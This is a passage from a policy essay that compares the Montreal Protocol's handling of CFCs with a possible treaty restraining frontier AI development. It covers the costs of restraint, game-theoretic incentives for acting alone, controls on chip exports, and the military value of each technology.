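Public alarm can make up for some missing scientific agreement, as it did when Americans gave up spray cans while the harm to the ozone layer was still a hypothesis. The belief that AI is dangerous has also spread beyond specialists. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Some of this concern may fade, because the poll followed a round of public warnings from people in the industry.

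Ozone loss met all three of Solomon's criteria, because it was personal, perceptible and practical. It became more personal when scientists found depletion in the north. Solomon had feared that only scientists would pay attention to a hole over uninhabited Antarctica, but the following year she went to Greenland and began to see the same chemistry closer to where people live.

AI is already a personal concern in some ways. People worry about their jobs, and Harris suggested on the podcast that AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, could do for AI what the Arctic findings did for ozone. But these are mostly different harms from the one a treaty on superintelligence would prevent. By contrast, the CFCs in a person's spray can were the same chemicals that threatened that person with cancer. A parent alarmed by a chatbot might be satisfied by age limits and safer products,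 and lose interest before anyone capped training runs.

The harm from advanced AI is less perceptible than ozone depletion was. The closest equivalent to the graph of Antarctic ozone is a story about AI agents breaking into a website, which experts interpret in two ways.

The practical part is also weak, for individuals as well as governments. Shoppers lost almost nothing by giving up spray cans, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription loses something useful, and businesses that want AI agents will keep paying for the next model.

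## What restraint would cost

It is harder to estimate what a company or country would lose than what a shopper loses by giving up spray cans, because "cost" can refer to quantities that can differ a hundredfold. It can mean what the controlled product sells for, the value of the goods that depend on it, the profit its producers would lose, or what society would pay to switch.

### What CFCs were worth

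World sales of CFCs were small. About 1.14 million tonnes a year at roughly $1.50 a kilogram comes to $1.7 billion. The Los Angeles Times put the market at $2.7 billion, perhaps because solvents such as CFC-113 cost more. DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, or 2 per cent of its revenue.

The goods that depended on CFCs were worth far more. The hosts of Your Undivided Attention, quoting Solomon's book, valued the American spray-can business at about $3 billion in 1973, and refrigeration and air conditioning at up to $5.5 billion. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that fought regulation, said that American goods and services worth $28 billion a year relied on CFCs, as did $135 billion of installed equipment. Those figures would measure the cost of a ban only if the goods, services and equipment disappeared along with the CFCs.

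CFC producers probably lost almost no profit. The main CFCs earned them little, and they stood to gain from scarcity. Starting in 1990, however, Congress took much of that gain by taxing CFCs at $1.37 a pound, about twice their old price.

Switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals required new equipment, more expensive substitutes and research. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. That is about $3.2 billion a year, or 0.01 per cent of world output at the time. Opponents expected much higher costs. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, forecast $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Lieberman still considered the costs substantial in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, more than ten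 years after the treaty. But even the institute's highest estimate averaged only about 0.15 per cent of American GDP a year.

### What AI is worth

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). About 93 per cent of it came from data centres. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia takes in about as much in a week as the world's CFC makers did in a year. Among frontier developers, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At October's pace, it would take in $81 billion a year.

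| Measure | CFCs, about 1987 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the product | $1.7 billion to $2.7 billion a year worldwide | Nvidia: $115.8 billion a quarter; Anthropic: $17 billion a quarter |
| Value of goods that depend on it | $28 billion a year in the US, by the industry's count | No reliable total |
| Producers' lost profit | Around zero, perhaps a gain | Potentially very large: Nvidia alone earns $65.3 billion a quarter |
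| Society's cost of switching | About $235 billion worldwide over seven decades | Depends on the kind of restraint |

Adding up the AI companies' sales would count the same money more than once. Anthropic pays cloud companies for computing, and those companies use the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts investment in American data centres and the computers inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Much of it comes from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, whose capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) forecasts that their spending will pass $800 billion in 2026. That would, for the first time, exceed the cash their businesses generate.

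The effect on American GDP is much smaller than this spending suggests. Furman, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, ran the boom through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. Data-centre investment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but Furman assumed that 75 per cent of the extra equipment and construction was imported, and imports don't add to GDP:

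1.3 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3 per cent of GDP

The stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6 per cent. The model implies that if both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. Much of the business lost would be that of chip exporters such as Taiwan and South Korea.

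Some of the money and labour would also move to other uses. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that demand from AI has pushed up the price of memory chips, and therefore of consumer electronics. Furman finds that construction of offices, factories and other business buildings, excluding data centres and power, fell 13 per cent in a year.

These estimates leave out whatever AI adds to productivity, which is hard to detect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting gains are likely.

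### Withdrawal, freeze and slowdown

Governments could withdraw the AI that people use today, leave today's models in use but halt development of more capable ones, or slow the largest training runs. These options would cost very different amounts.

Judging by the productivity evidence, withdrawing AI systems that people already use would probably reduce measured output only modestly. But GDP excludes most of the value that users get from free chatbots, and firms that had reorganised their work around AI would have to reorganise it again. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive every year as more firms adopt AI. Hardly anyone proposes a full withdrawal, and even the Scher draft treaty does not.

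Under a freeze, people could keep using today's models, and firms that have barely started using AI could go on adopting it, so much of the benefit of those models would still arrive. The world would lose whatever better models would have done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. If better AI would eventually save a million lives a year, each year of delay would mean a million more deaths. Replacing refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol carried no comparable risk. Any estimate of the loss from a freeze depends almost entirely on how far one believes forecasts like Amodei's, and his company sells the technology.

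A slowdown would postpone gains more than cancel them, and later gains might arrive almost on time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops improving its models for a while as its supply of compute keeps growing. Suppose it would have reached some milestone s years after the pause began, and the pause lasts d years. If compute doubles every year, the laboratory reaches the milestone after p years instead, where

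2ᵖ = 2ˢ + 2ᵈ − 1

If a laboratory pauses for one year, a milestone due one year after the pause began arrives seven months late. It arrives p years after the pause began, where 2ᵖ = 3, so p is about 1.6. A milestone due after three years arrives only two months late. These delays are shorter than the pause because the laboratory restarts with far more compute than it had when it stopped, so it progresses faster.

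This reduces the losses from a pause but makes its end more dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that compute left idle under an agreement could produce a very fast jump in capability once the agreement ended. The model also assumes that companies keep buying chips during the pause, which they might not do if the chips had to sit unused.

A limit on only the largest training runs would directly idle little equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for a current frontier run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Even $10 billion is little more than 1 per cent of what the five big spenders are investing in 2026. Most of the chips could keep serving customers and running smaller experiments.

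The cost depends more on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and he wants slower progress without a halt to training. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for a pause as soon as possible, followed by many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, a slowdown of a year or two would be too short to achieve its purpose.

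### Gains that investors have already paid for

A freeze or a slowdown should be easier to accept than a withdrawal of existing systems, because it would mostly forgo future gains, and people usually fight harder to keep what they have than to get something new. But investors have already paid for many of those gains, so they would experience a freeze as an immediate loss.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. By the end of the first day's trading it was worth about $1.75 trillion, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports. That is almost 22 times its annual revenue at October's pace. Suppose that revenue never grew, that a quarter of it became profit, and that investors paid 20 times yearly profit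 for the shares:

$81 billion × 0.25 × 20 ≈ $405 billion

The margin and the multiple are invented, but neither is low. On these assumptions, more than three-quarters of the company's market value depends on future growth.

A universal freeze could hurt Anthropic even if its customers stayed. Open-weight developers would catch up with the frozen frontier, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of running a model. Users would benefit from the lower prices, which is one reason the producers' loss is not the same as society's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An agreement that also bound the rivals would remove that threat, but it would rule out the plan too, which is the main promise to shareholders.

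Anthropic has also committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Some contracts require payment even for capacity the company doesn't use. Ortutay describes the company as unprofitable under standard accounting. Mowshowitz answers that the loss came mainly from revaluing convertible notes as the share price rose, and that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. Either way, the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) similarly concludes that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment.

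Compensation on the scale of the ozone treaty's would help little here. The treaty's Multilateral Fund has collected $5 billion over more than three decades, which would cover less than a month of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year.

Furman's forecast of a mild slowdown may be too optimistic if a treaty ended the boom abruptly. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how companies now pay for data centres through leases, joint ventures and private loans, which add debt and hide who owes what. If lenders suddenly learned that nobody would need the next generation of data centres, losses could spread in ways that a general model of the economy might not capture.

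AI companies would not necessarily unite against restraint. On 14 September 2026, after heads of AI companies called for slower development, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.3 per cent and those of its rival AMD by 4 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating the companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. Alphabet is perhaps the closest equivalent to DuPont, since it develops frontier models but earns most of its money from other things, whereas Nvidia and Anthropic depend mainly on AI for their income.

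One day's fall in the share price is a poor measure of the full cost, because it also depends on how much the news raised investors' estimate of the chance of a slowdown. If that estimate rose by only 10 percentage points, a 3.3 per cent fall implies that a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third.

### Strawberries and fertiliser

The ozone treaty was weaker where users expected restraint to cost them a lot. Farmers injected methyl bromide into the soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The parties brought it under the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that industrialised countries would stop using it by 2005. But a government could claim an exemption if growers had no feasible alternative and losing the pesticide would cause "significant market disruption". The test for CFCs had been stricter. Users had to show that a use was necessary for health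 or safety, as asthma inhalers were, or critical to the functioning of society.

In 2005, when methyl bromide was supposed to be banned, the parties still allowed the United States about 37 per cent of the amount it had used in 1991. California's strawberry growers, whose crop was worth a little over $1 billion a year, kept receiving exemptions until 2016. They eventually switched to other fumigants and methods, and strawberries remained on sale.

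Farming also releases nitrous oxide, mostly when soil microbes break down fertiliser and manure. In the stratosphere the gas produces nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. A tonne does only about 1.7 per cent as much damage as a tonne of CFC-11, but people emit roughly 11 million tonnes a year:

11,000,000 × 0.017 ≈ 190,000 weighted tonnes

That is more than three times the damage from the world's CFC-11 emissions in 2019. The parties have never added nitrous oxide to their list of controlled substances. An obvious reason is that the food supply depends on fertiliser, though this is probably not the only one. Inspectors also cannot put a meter on every field, and the climate treaties already cover the gas. Cost does not explain why the parties also left out a small number of chemical plants that emit nitrous oxide and could stop fairly cheaply.

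Methyl bromide is the more worrying precedent for AI. An industry with a billion-dollar crop delayed the end of the pesticide by 11 years, even though the treaty had strong institutions and wide public support. AI has trillions of dollars of investment and users in almost every industry, so any treaty would probably contain exemptions from the start. Exemptions that allowed 37 per cent of the earlier amount of methyl bromide still removed 63 per cent of the damage, but an exemption for one AI laboratory could allow the very model that a treaty was meant to prevent. Negotiators could therefore be much more generous with exemptions for using existing models than for training new ones.

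### Whether the forecasts would prove too high

Supporters of regulation often reply that industries exaggerate what a rule will cost. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) finds a clear pattern of such exaggeration by companies and trade associations. Official forecasts also tend to be too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares forecasts with results for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, and finds that the forecasts were too high for 12 and too low for six.

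The evidence on whether forecasts overstated the cost of cutting CFCs is mixed. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, used the later market prices of CFCs to estimate the actual cost of giving up one more kilogram. Forecasts from May 1986 were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but slightly too low for CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, appear to have been too low.

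*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that a run of high forecasts does not prove bias either. If a rule has an 80 per cent chance of costing $50 million and a 20 per cent chance of costing $300 million, its expected cost is $100 million. A forecaster who predicts $100 million for many such rules will be too high about four times out of five, but right on average, because the occasional $300 million rule offsets the overestimates.

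The reply works best for switching costs, because companies forced to switch find cheaper ways to do it. Under a freeze on AI, the main loss would be the improvements that never came, and nobody could make up for that through innovation without breaking the freeze. Forecasts of those improvements may well be inflated, since many come from companies that are raising money, and the weak productivity figures are a reason for some scepticism. But the Federal Reserve economists who have found so little gain so far also expect large gains.

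Innovation would lower the cost of a compute cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past algorithmic improvements researchers could have developed under various caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. A cap would then cost less than its opponents feared, but largely because it would restrain AI development less than intended. Harrington and colleagues found something similar in the regulations they studied, which often cost less than expected because they had cut less pollution than planned. The replacements for CFCs, by contrast, lowered the cost of the ozone treaty without weakening it.

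## Whether a leading state gains by acting alone

A government will accept a cost more readily if its country would benefit overall even if no other country acted. The American government estimated that this was true of the United States with CFCs. Many other countries would not have gained by acting alone, and the treaty's members used trade limits and payments to bring them in.

### The American calculation

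Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, asked why the United States championed the ozone treaty but rejected the 1997 Kyoto treaty on climate change. Much of his answer rests on a table from a book by the economist Scott Barrett, which compares what the United States would gain from making the Montreal Protocol's cuts alone and from making them with everyone else. The table's money figures match those in the *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued with its rules for carrying out the treaty. The figures below for deaths and for ozone loss in 2075 are also from EPA.

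| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the US (1985 dollars) | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| American skin cancer deaths avoided, people born before 2075 | – | 1.2 million | 3.65 million |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2075 | 50% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
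| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By EPA's estimates, acting alone would have brought the United States $1,373 billion in benefits, about 65 times the cost, or 34 times if the cost reached EPA's upper estimate of $40 billion. Avoided skin cancer deaths account for $1,324 billion of the benefits. The other benefits EPA could put a dollar value on, including fewer non-fatal cancers and cataracts and less harm to crops and fish, total less than $50 billion.

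The total therefore depends heavily on how EPA valued a life saved decades later. It started from $3 million, raised that figure by about 1.5 per cent a year as incomes grew, and discounted future benefits by 2 per cent a year. The two rates nearly cancel out. Compared with a death avoided in 1985, a death avoided in 2075 counts for

(1.015 ÷ 1.02)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.64

At a discount rate of 6 per cent, it would count for only 0.02. When EPA combined that rate with a value of $2 million a life, the benefit of acting alone was much smaller, at $19 billion, but still nearly four times the $5 billion cost.

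Critics disputed both the benefits and the costs in the calculation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's 32 Trillion Negligible Risk* (2011) accuses the agency of grossly overstating the danger of skin cancer, though it addresses a later EPA analysis, from the early 1990s. The institute also thought official studies understated the cost of the phase-out. But even its own highest forecast, $99.4 billion, is only a fourteenth of EPA's main estimate of the benefit from acting alone, so a critic would have to be right about both the costs and the benefits to overturn the result.

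EPA also assumed that Americans would go on sunbathing as before. President Reagan's economic advisers made the same assumption in their own estimate, but pointed out that staying out of the sun is also a loss. EPA left out some benefits too, including less pain from skin cancer and most of the avoided damage to wild plants and sea life.

The date is a better reason for caution. EPA finished the analysis in August 1988, almost a year after the United States had signed, so it can't have persuaded anyone to sign. EPA included the acting-alone case only for comparison. Officials had a different estimate in front of them in May 1987, in papers filed with the Council on Environmental Quality's *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone* (1987). The economic advisers put the benefits of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at about 100 times the cost, but they were assessing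 the proposed treaty. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who called their study a major break in the argument within the administration.

In the same papers, a working group of officials advised that acting alone "would not be effective", because the United States accounted for only 27 per cent of the world's CFC use. This advice is compatible with EPA's later figures. Acting alone would have delayed the damage to the ozone layer without preventing it, and the delay would have been worth a great deal to the people alive during it.

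The table's last row understates this delay. EPA's model could not handle losses above 50 per cent, so losses were capped there. In the model, they reached that cap by 2075 without controls and around 2100 with the United States acting alone, a delay of roughly 25 years.

A lawsuit also forced the officials to take acting alone seriously. An environmental group had sued EPA under the Clean Air Act, which set a low threshold for regulation, and a court had ordered the agency to propose a decision by December 1987. If the talks failed, American companies might face rules that did not apply to their foreign rivals. Negotiators could therefore treat a treaty as an improvement on acting alone rather than on doing nothing. None of the AI laws described earlier bans a model for its size, so none would put American negotiators in that position.

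The rule behind the calculation is that a country gains by acting alone if

its own benefit from its own restraint > its own cost

Sunstein allows that interest groups or moral commitments can override this rule. Magraw (2008) replied that the comparison with Kyoto underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures are needed to address it. This is a fair warning against explaining the whole history with two numbers, but the numbers do help explain why a government suspicious of regulation pressed for deeper cuts than the Europeans wanted.

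### Changing the sums for everyone else

EPA estimated that the United States would gain another $2,202 billion, at no extra cost, if the rest of the world joined the Montreal Protocol, so it had good reason to put money and diplomatic effort into recruiting other countries. Many donors have together contributed $5 billion to the Multilateral Fund over three decades, which is about 0.2 per cent of that gain.

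Other governments weighed different gains and losses. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. The main benefit for the United States was fewer skin cancers. The working group noted that darker skin gives some protection against the most common types, so many developing countries were unlikely to give this benefit much weight. India and China also pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs.

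For a country like this, joining makes sense if

benefit from joining + trade it would otherwise lose + payments > cost of the cuts

The treaty's designers could do little about the first term, so they worked on the others. By May 1987, governments broadly agreed that members should not import the controlled chemicals in bulk from non-members. They were still arguing about exports, sales of technology, goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. The United States wanted to encourage countries to join and to stop non-members from profiting at members' expense.

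Trade limits also protected the members' cuts. DuPont warned that unless nearly every country joined, other manufacturers would move production to countries outside the treaty. The damage would then have come from those countries instead. Limits on what they could sell made moving there less attractive.

This kind of pressure grows as a treaty gains members. A country loses very little by staying out while most of its trading partners do the same, but once they have joined, it has few places left to buy CFCs or sell goods that contain them. The treaty could take effect only after states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the limits put pressure on non-members from the start.

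Concessions were the riskier tool. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, during which they could increase their use of the controlled chemicals for basic domestic needs. The working group calculated that the concessions then under discussion could double the ceiling on world production if countries used them in full. It accepted some of that risk because the fastest-growing users would otherwise have ignored the treaty.

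A leading state that restrains itself may earn some credibility, but others don't necessarily follow. Before the Montreal Protocol, the United States tried to lead by example. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and, from 1983, asked other countries to do the same, which would have cost the United States almost nothing. Canada and Sweden had taken similar steps, but the European Community refused and overtook the United States as a source of CFCs.

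### The rule applied to AI

With AI, the benefit of restraint is a lower chance of catastrophe, and the cost includes any lead that a state gives up over its rivals. A state gains by acting alone if

(fall in risk from acting alone) × loss > cost + lost lead

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that a catastrophe would do a state 100 units of harm, and that the state would lose 2 units through restraint, counting the benefits it forgoes and the lead it gives up, part of which may be military. Restraint is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If stopping alone lowers the risk by 1 point, the benefit is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the state should carry on. If a joint halt lowers it by 5 points, the benefit is 5, and the halt is clearly worthwhile.

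A state might pass the test alone if it thought its own systems were the main danger. If it attributed 4 of the 5 points to its own laboratories, it would gain 4 units by closing them and lose 2. This reasoning would support Raskin's suggestion that China might ban uncontrollable AI at home before anyone else did. But the state would also have to be right about its rivals, because most of the 4 points would return if one of them built the same system by the same methods a few months later.

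How much a pause lowers the risk depends mainly on how much time it adds for safety research. Scher and colleagues guess in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone would add about six months, and one shared with China perhaps a couple of years. Suppose that safety research lowers the risk by 2 points a year, and that the United States gains from a pause only if it lowers the risk by more than 2 points. A two-year joint pause would lower the risk by 4 points, which is enough, but six months alone would lower it by only 1. For the United States to gain by pausing alone, research would have to lower the risk by more than 4 points a year.

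The six-month figure is a guess, and Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence. Still, the true figure would have to be fifty times longer to match the 25 years that the United States could have gained for the ozone layer. A leader that spent its six months on safety research and then resumed development would also have used up its lead, so it could not do this again.

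The size of the loss matters as much as the reduction in risk. The EPA counted the deaths of people not yet born almost as heavily as those of people alive at the time. A government that did the same for AI might put the loss at 1,000 units instead of 100, so reducing the risk by even 1 percentage point would be worth 10 units. It would also have to count AI's possible benefits to those future people, which a short pause would only delay but extinction would prevent. This is one reason people who roughly agree about the risk can disagree completely about acting alone.

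### Prisoner's dilemma or mutual assurance

A state that would lose by acting alone is often said to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Barrett (1999) treats many international environmental problems as resembling this game. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. Both games can end in a race, but the race is much easier to prevent in an assurance game.

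The rule in the previous section can distinguish them. In an example with two similar states, we split the cost of 2 into 1 unit of forgone benefits and 1 unit of lost lead. If only one state races, it gains the unit of lead that the other loses. The table shows a state's loss in each case, so lower numbers are better.

| | Each racer adds 1 point of risk | One racer creates 4 points, two create 5 |
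|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 1 |
| It races alone | 0 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 6 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. A state loses less by racing, whether the other state holds back (0 against 1) or races (2 against 3). In the last column, a state still loses more by holding back alone (6) than by racing (5). But if its rival holds back, it loses 1 by holding back too and 3 by racing. This makes it a game of mutual assurance, even though holding back alone lowers the risk by 1 point in both columns.

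The columns differ in how much danger a single racer creates. Harms that grow with the number of developers tend to produce the middle column. If the danger is that one uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin everyone, the first racer creates most of it and the second adds little. A government that believes this has no reason to want to win the race.

act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, reaches a similar conclusion from ranked payoffs. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but it can become a stag hunt as the fish run out and the prize for cheating shrinks. With AI, nothing runs out, the race may have only one round, and a rival's safety failures are mostly invisible. So act65 expects the dilemma to last for as long as each side believes it can race and win. The way out is evidence that a racer is likely to lose control of what it builds, in which case the prize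 for cheating disappears.

Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development meets all five conditions for a "structural tragedy" and would be harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons or climate change were. But one of the five conditions is that racing is the better choice whatever others do. A government that took the danger of losing control seriously would stop believing this, so the argument assumes much of what is in dispute. Dasdan is more convincing about enforcement, since even governments that would all like to stop need some way of knowing that the others have stopped.

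In the assurance column, that knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. If x is the chance that the other state holds back, a state should hold back too when

x + 6(1 − x) < 3x + 5(1 − x)

which works out at x greater than one third. Inspections of the kind Baker and colleagues describe could plausibly give that much confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma they wouldn't be enough, because a state would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. It would also need a penalty or a reward worth more than 1 unit.

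Both governments have to see the danger, however. If Washington's beliefs match the last column and Beijing's match the middle one, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, will race too. A government that thought winning would permanently end strategic competition could also value the lost lead at far more than 1 unit. If the total loss were 20 instead of 2, holding back with its rival would be the better choice only if racing alone created more than 20 points of risk. Most of the expert estimates of catastrophe described earlier are above 2 per cent, but many are below 20. The same evidence could therefore lead to either game, depending on how much each government values winning.

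Having few important players does not determine whether countries can sustain cooperation either. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that when no outside authority can enforce an agreement, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Depending on the problem, that limit can be as low as two countries or as high as 200.

### Withholding chips and models

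Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a trade limit because so few countries can make them. Scher and colleagues propose that members control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them, and add economic sanctions and visa bans where necessary. States that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The researchers expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly everyone else.

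That is believable for most countries. A middle-sized state outside such a coalition would have no legal source of frontier chips and little chance of catching up without them. Chip controls would also deal with the problem DuPont raised. A developer that moved abroad to escape the rules could take its staff and code, but it would still need tens of thousands of chips.

China is the harder case because the coalition depends on it, and the threat to withhold chips will stop working once China can supply itself. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with large countries that could build their own CFC plants. They restricted those countries' trade, but also offered them money and extra time to phase out CFCs. An AI treaty would probably have to offer China chips under inspection and an equal say in running the agreement, which would matter much more than cash.

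Today's American controls on chip exports differ from the ozone trade limits, though people sometimes compare the two. A country could escape the ozone limits by joining the treaty, or even by following its main rules without joining. The chip rules depend on where the buyer is and how powerful the chip is. No Chinese promise to limit training would remove the licence requirement, so the rules may slow China down but give it no reason to hold back. Beijing can also easily see them as a way to keep a lead, because the United States is still racing to develop AI itself. In 1987, by contrast, American negotiators were proposing to cut their own country's CFCs by as much as everyone else's.

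If the controls were conditional on membership, a new member could buy chips, withdraw, and keep using them, because chips last for years. The ozone treaty did not face this risk. Before relying on access to chips as a reward for joining, members would want the chips kept in monitored buildings, and perhaps some way to disable them.

Withholding models is a weaker threat still. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off customers in a non-party within minutes. This would hurt companies that rely on the model, but they could switch to an open-weight one. The threat would also mean little to China, which has strong models of its own.

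Governments could go further and refuse goods and services made with forbidden AI, as some wanted to do in 1987 for goods made with CFCs. But while a customs officer can find the CFCs in a refrigerator, nobody can reliably tell from a piece of software or a new drug which model helped design it.

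## Military and strategic value

A state that restrained its AI would give up a lead that is partly military. Ozone-depleting chemicals also had military importance, since tanks, warships and combat aircraft all depended on them. But the chemicals lacked strategic value, meaning value that comes from having more or better of something than a rival has.

### Halons in tanks, CFCs in electronics

Halon-1301 can stop a fuel explosion inside an armoured vehicle in a fraction of a second, at a concentration the crew can breathe for a short time. *Halon Redistribution/Recovery/Recycling/Reclaiming*, a guide for US military users, lists ships, aircraft engines, aircraft fuel tanks and the crew compartments of armoured vehicles among halon's mission-critical uses.

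CFC-113 mattered to the military because of procurement rules. The US military had its own specification for it as a cleaning solvent (EverySpec, *MIL-C-81302D, Military Specification*, 1985). MicroCare, a maker of cleaning fluids, recalls that the military used to dictate even which solvents its suppliers could use, and that CFC-113 was the most popular for electronics. A supplier that preferred a water-based process like AT&T's could not simply switch.

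The Pentagon bought more than 16 million pounds (about 7,300 tonnes) of the regulated chemicals in 1990, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That amount was equal to less than 1 per cent of the world's CFC use in the mid-1980s.

### Stockpiles and rewritten specifications

The Montreal Protocol limits only what a country makes and trades, so an army can refill a tank's fire extinguisher with halon from an old cylinder without breaking any limit. The parties could also exempt small amounts of new production for essential uses, but existing halon stocks made this mostly unnecessary.

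In 1989 a Pentagon directive required the armed services to secure enough CFCs and halons for mission-critical uses that had no substitute yet, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Army ODS Reserve* (2020). A central reserve followed in August 1992. It collects chemicals that military users no longer need, cleans them and issues them to units that still depend on them, according to the DoD ODS Reserve's *Supporting the Military while Protecting the Ozone Layer*.

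The specifications took longer to change. GAO called for the Pentagon to revise them, and a new electronics standard in the 1990s let manufacturers use any solvent they could show worked as well as the old one. In *MIL-STD-1330D(SH) Appendix E* (1996), the US Navy still preferred CFC-113 for cleaning gauges, but only for users with permission to draw on the reserves. In a later edition, the preferred solvent does not damage ozone.

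Some military uses of halon have never ended. In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency acted to protect the remaining halon-1301 because companies were destroying it to earn carbon credits (International Fire and Safety Journal's *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks* (2025)). According to Jensen Hughes, a fire-safety consultancy, one of the treaty's expert committees expects supplies for the continuing uses to run out around 2035, give or take four years. By then the armed forces will have used halon for about four decades after production ended. The ozone layer could withstand this because halon does no damage while it stays in its cylinder.

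No state gained an advantage over a rival by keeping its halon. An army needs enough to protect its own vehicles, but extra halon would not help it win a battle, and its extinguishers did not threaten other armies. The U.S. Department of Defense says it developed the first alternatives to halon-1301 for certain weapon systems, and it lost nothing if other armies copied them.

### Why AI is different

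The same general AI capability serves commerce, intelligence and war, and much of its value to a state depends on being ahead. The ozone chemicals never had these two properties together. For example, skill at finding software flaws is useful for both repair and attack. If both sides have equally good models, the defender has a fair chance of finding each flaw first, but a side that is six months ahead can find flaws that the other cannot yet see.

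In the 2026 war on Iran, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, which ordinary businesses also buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

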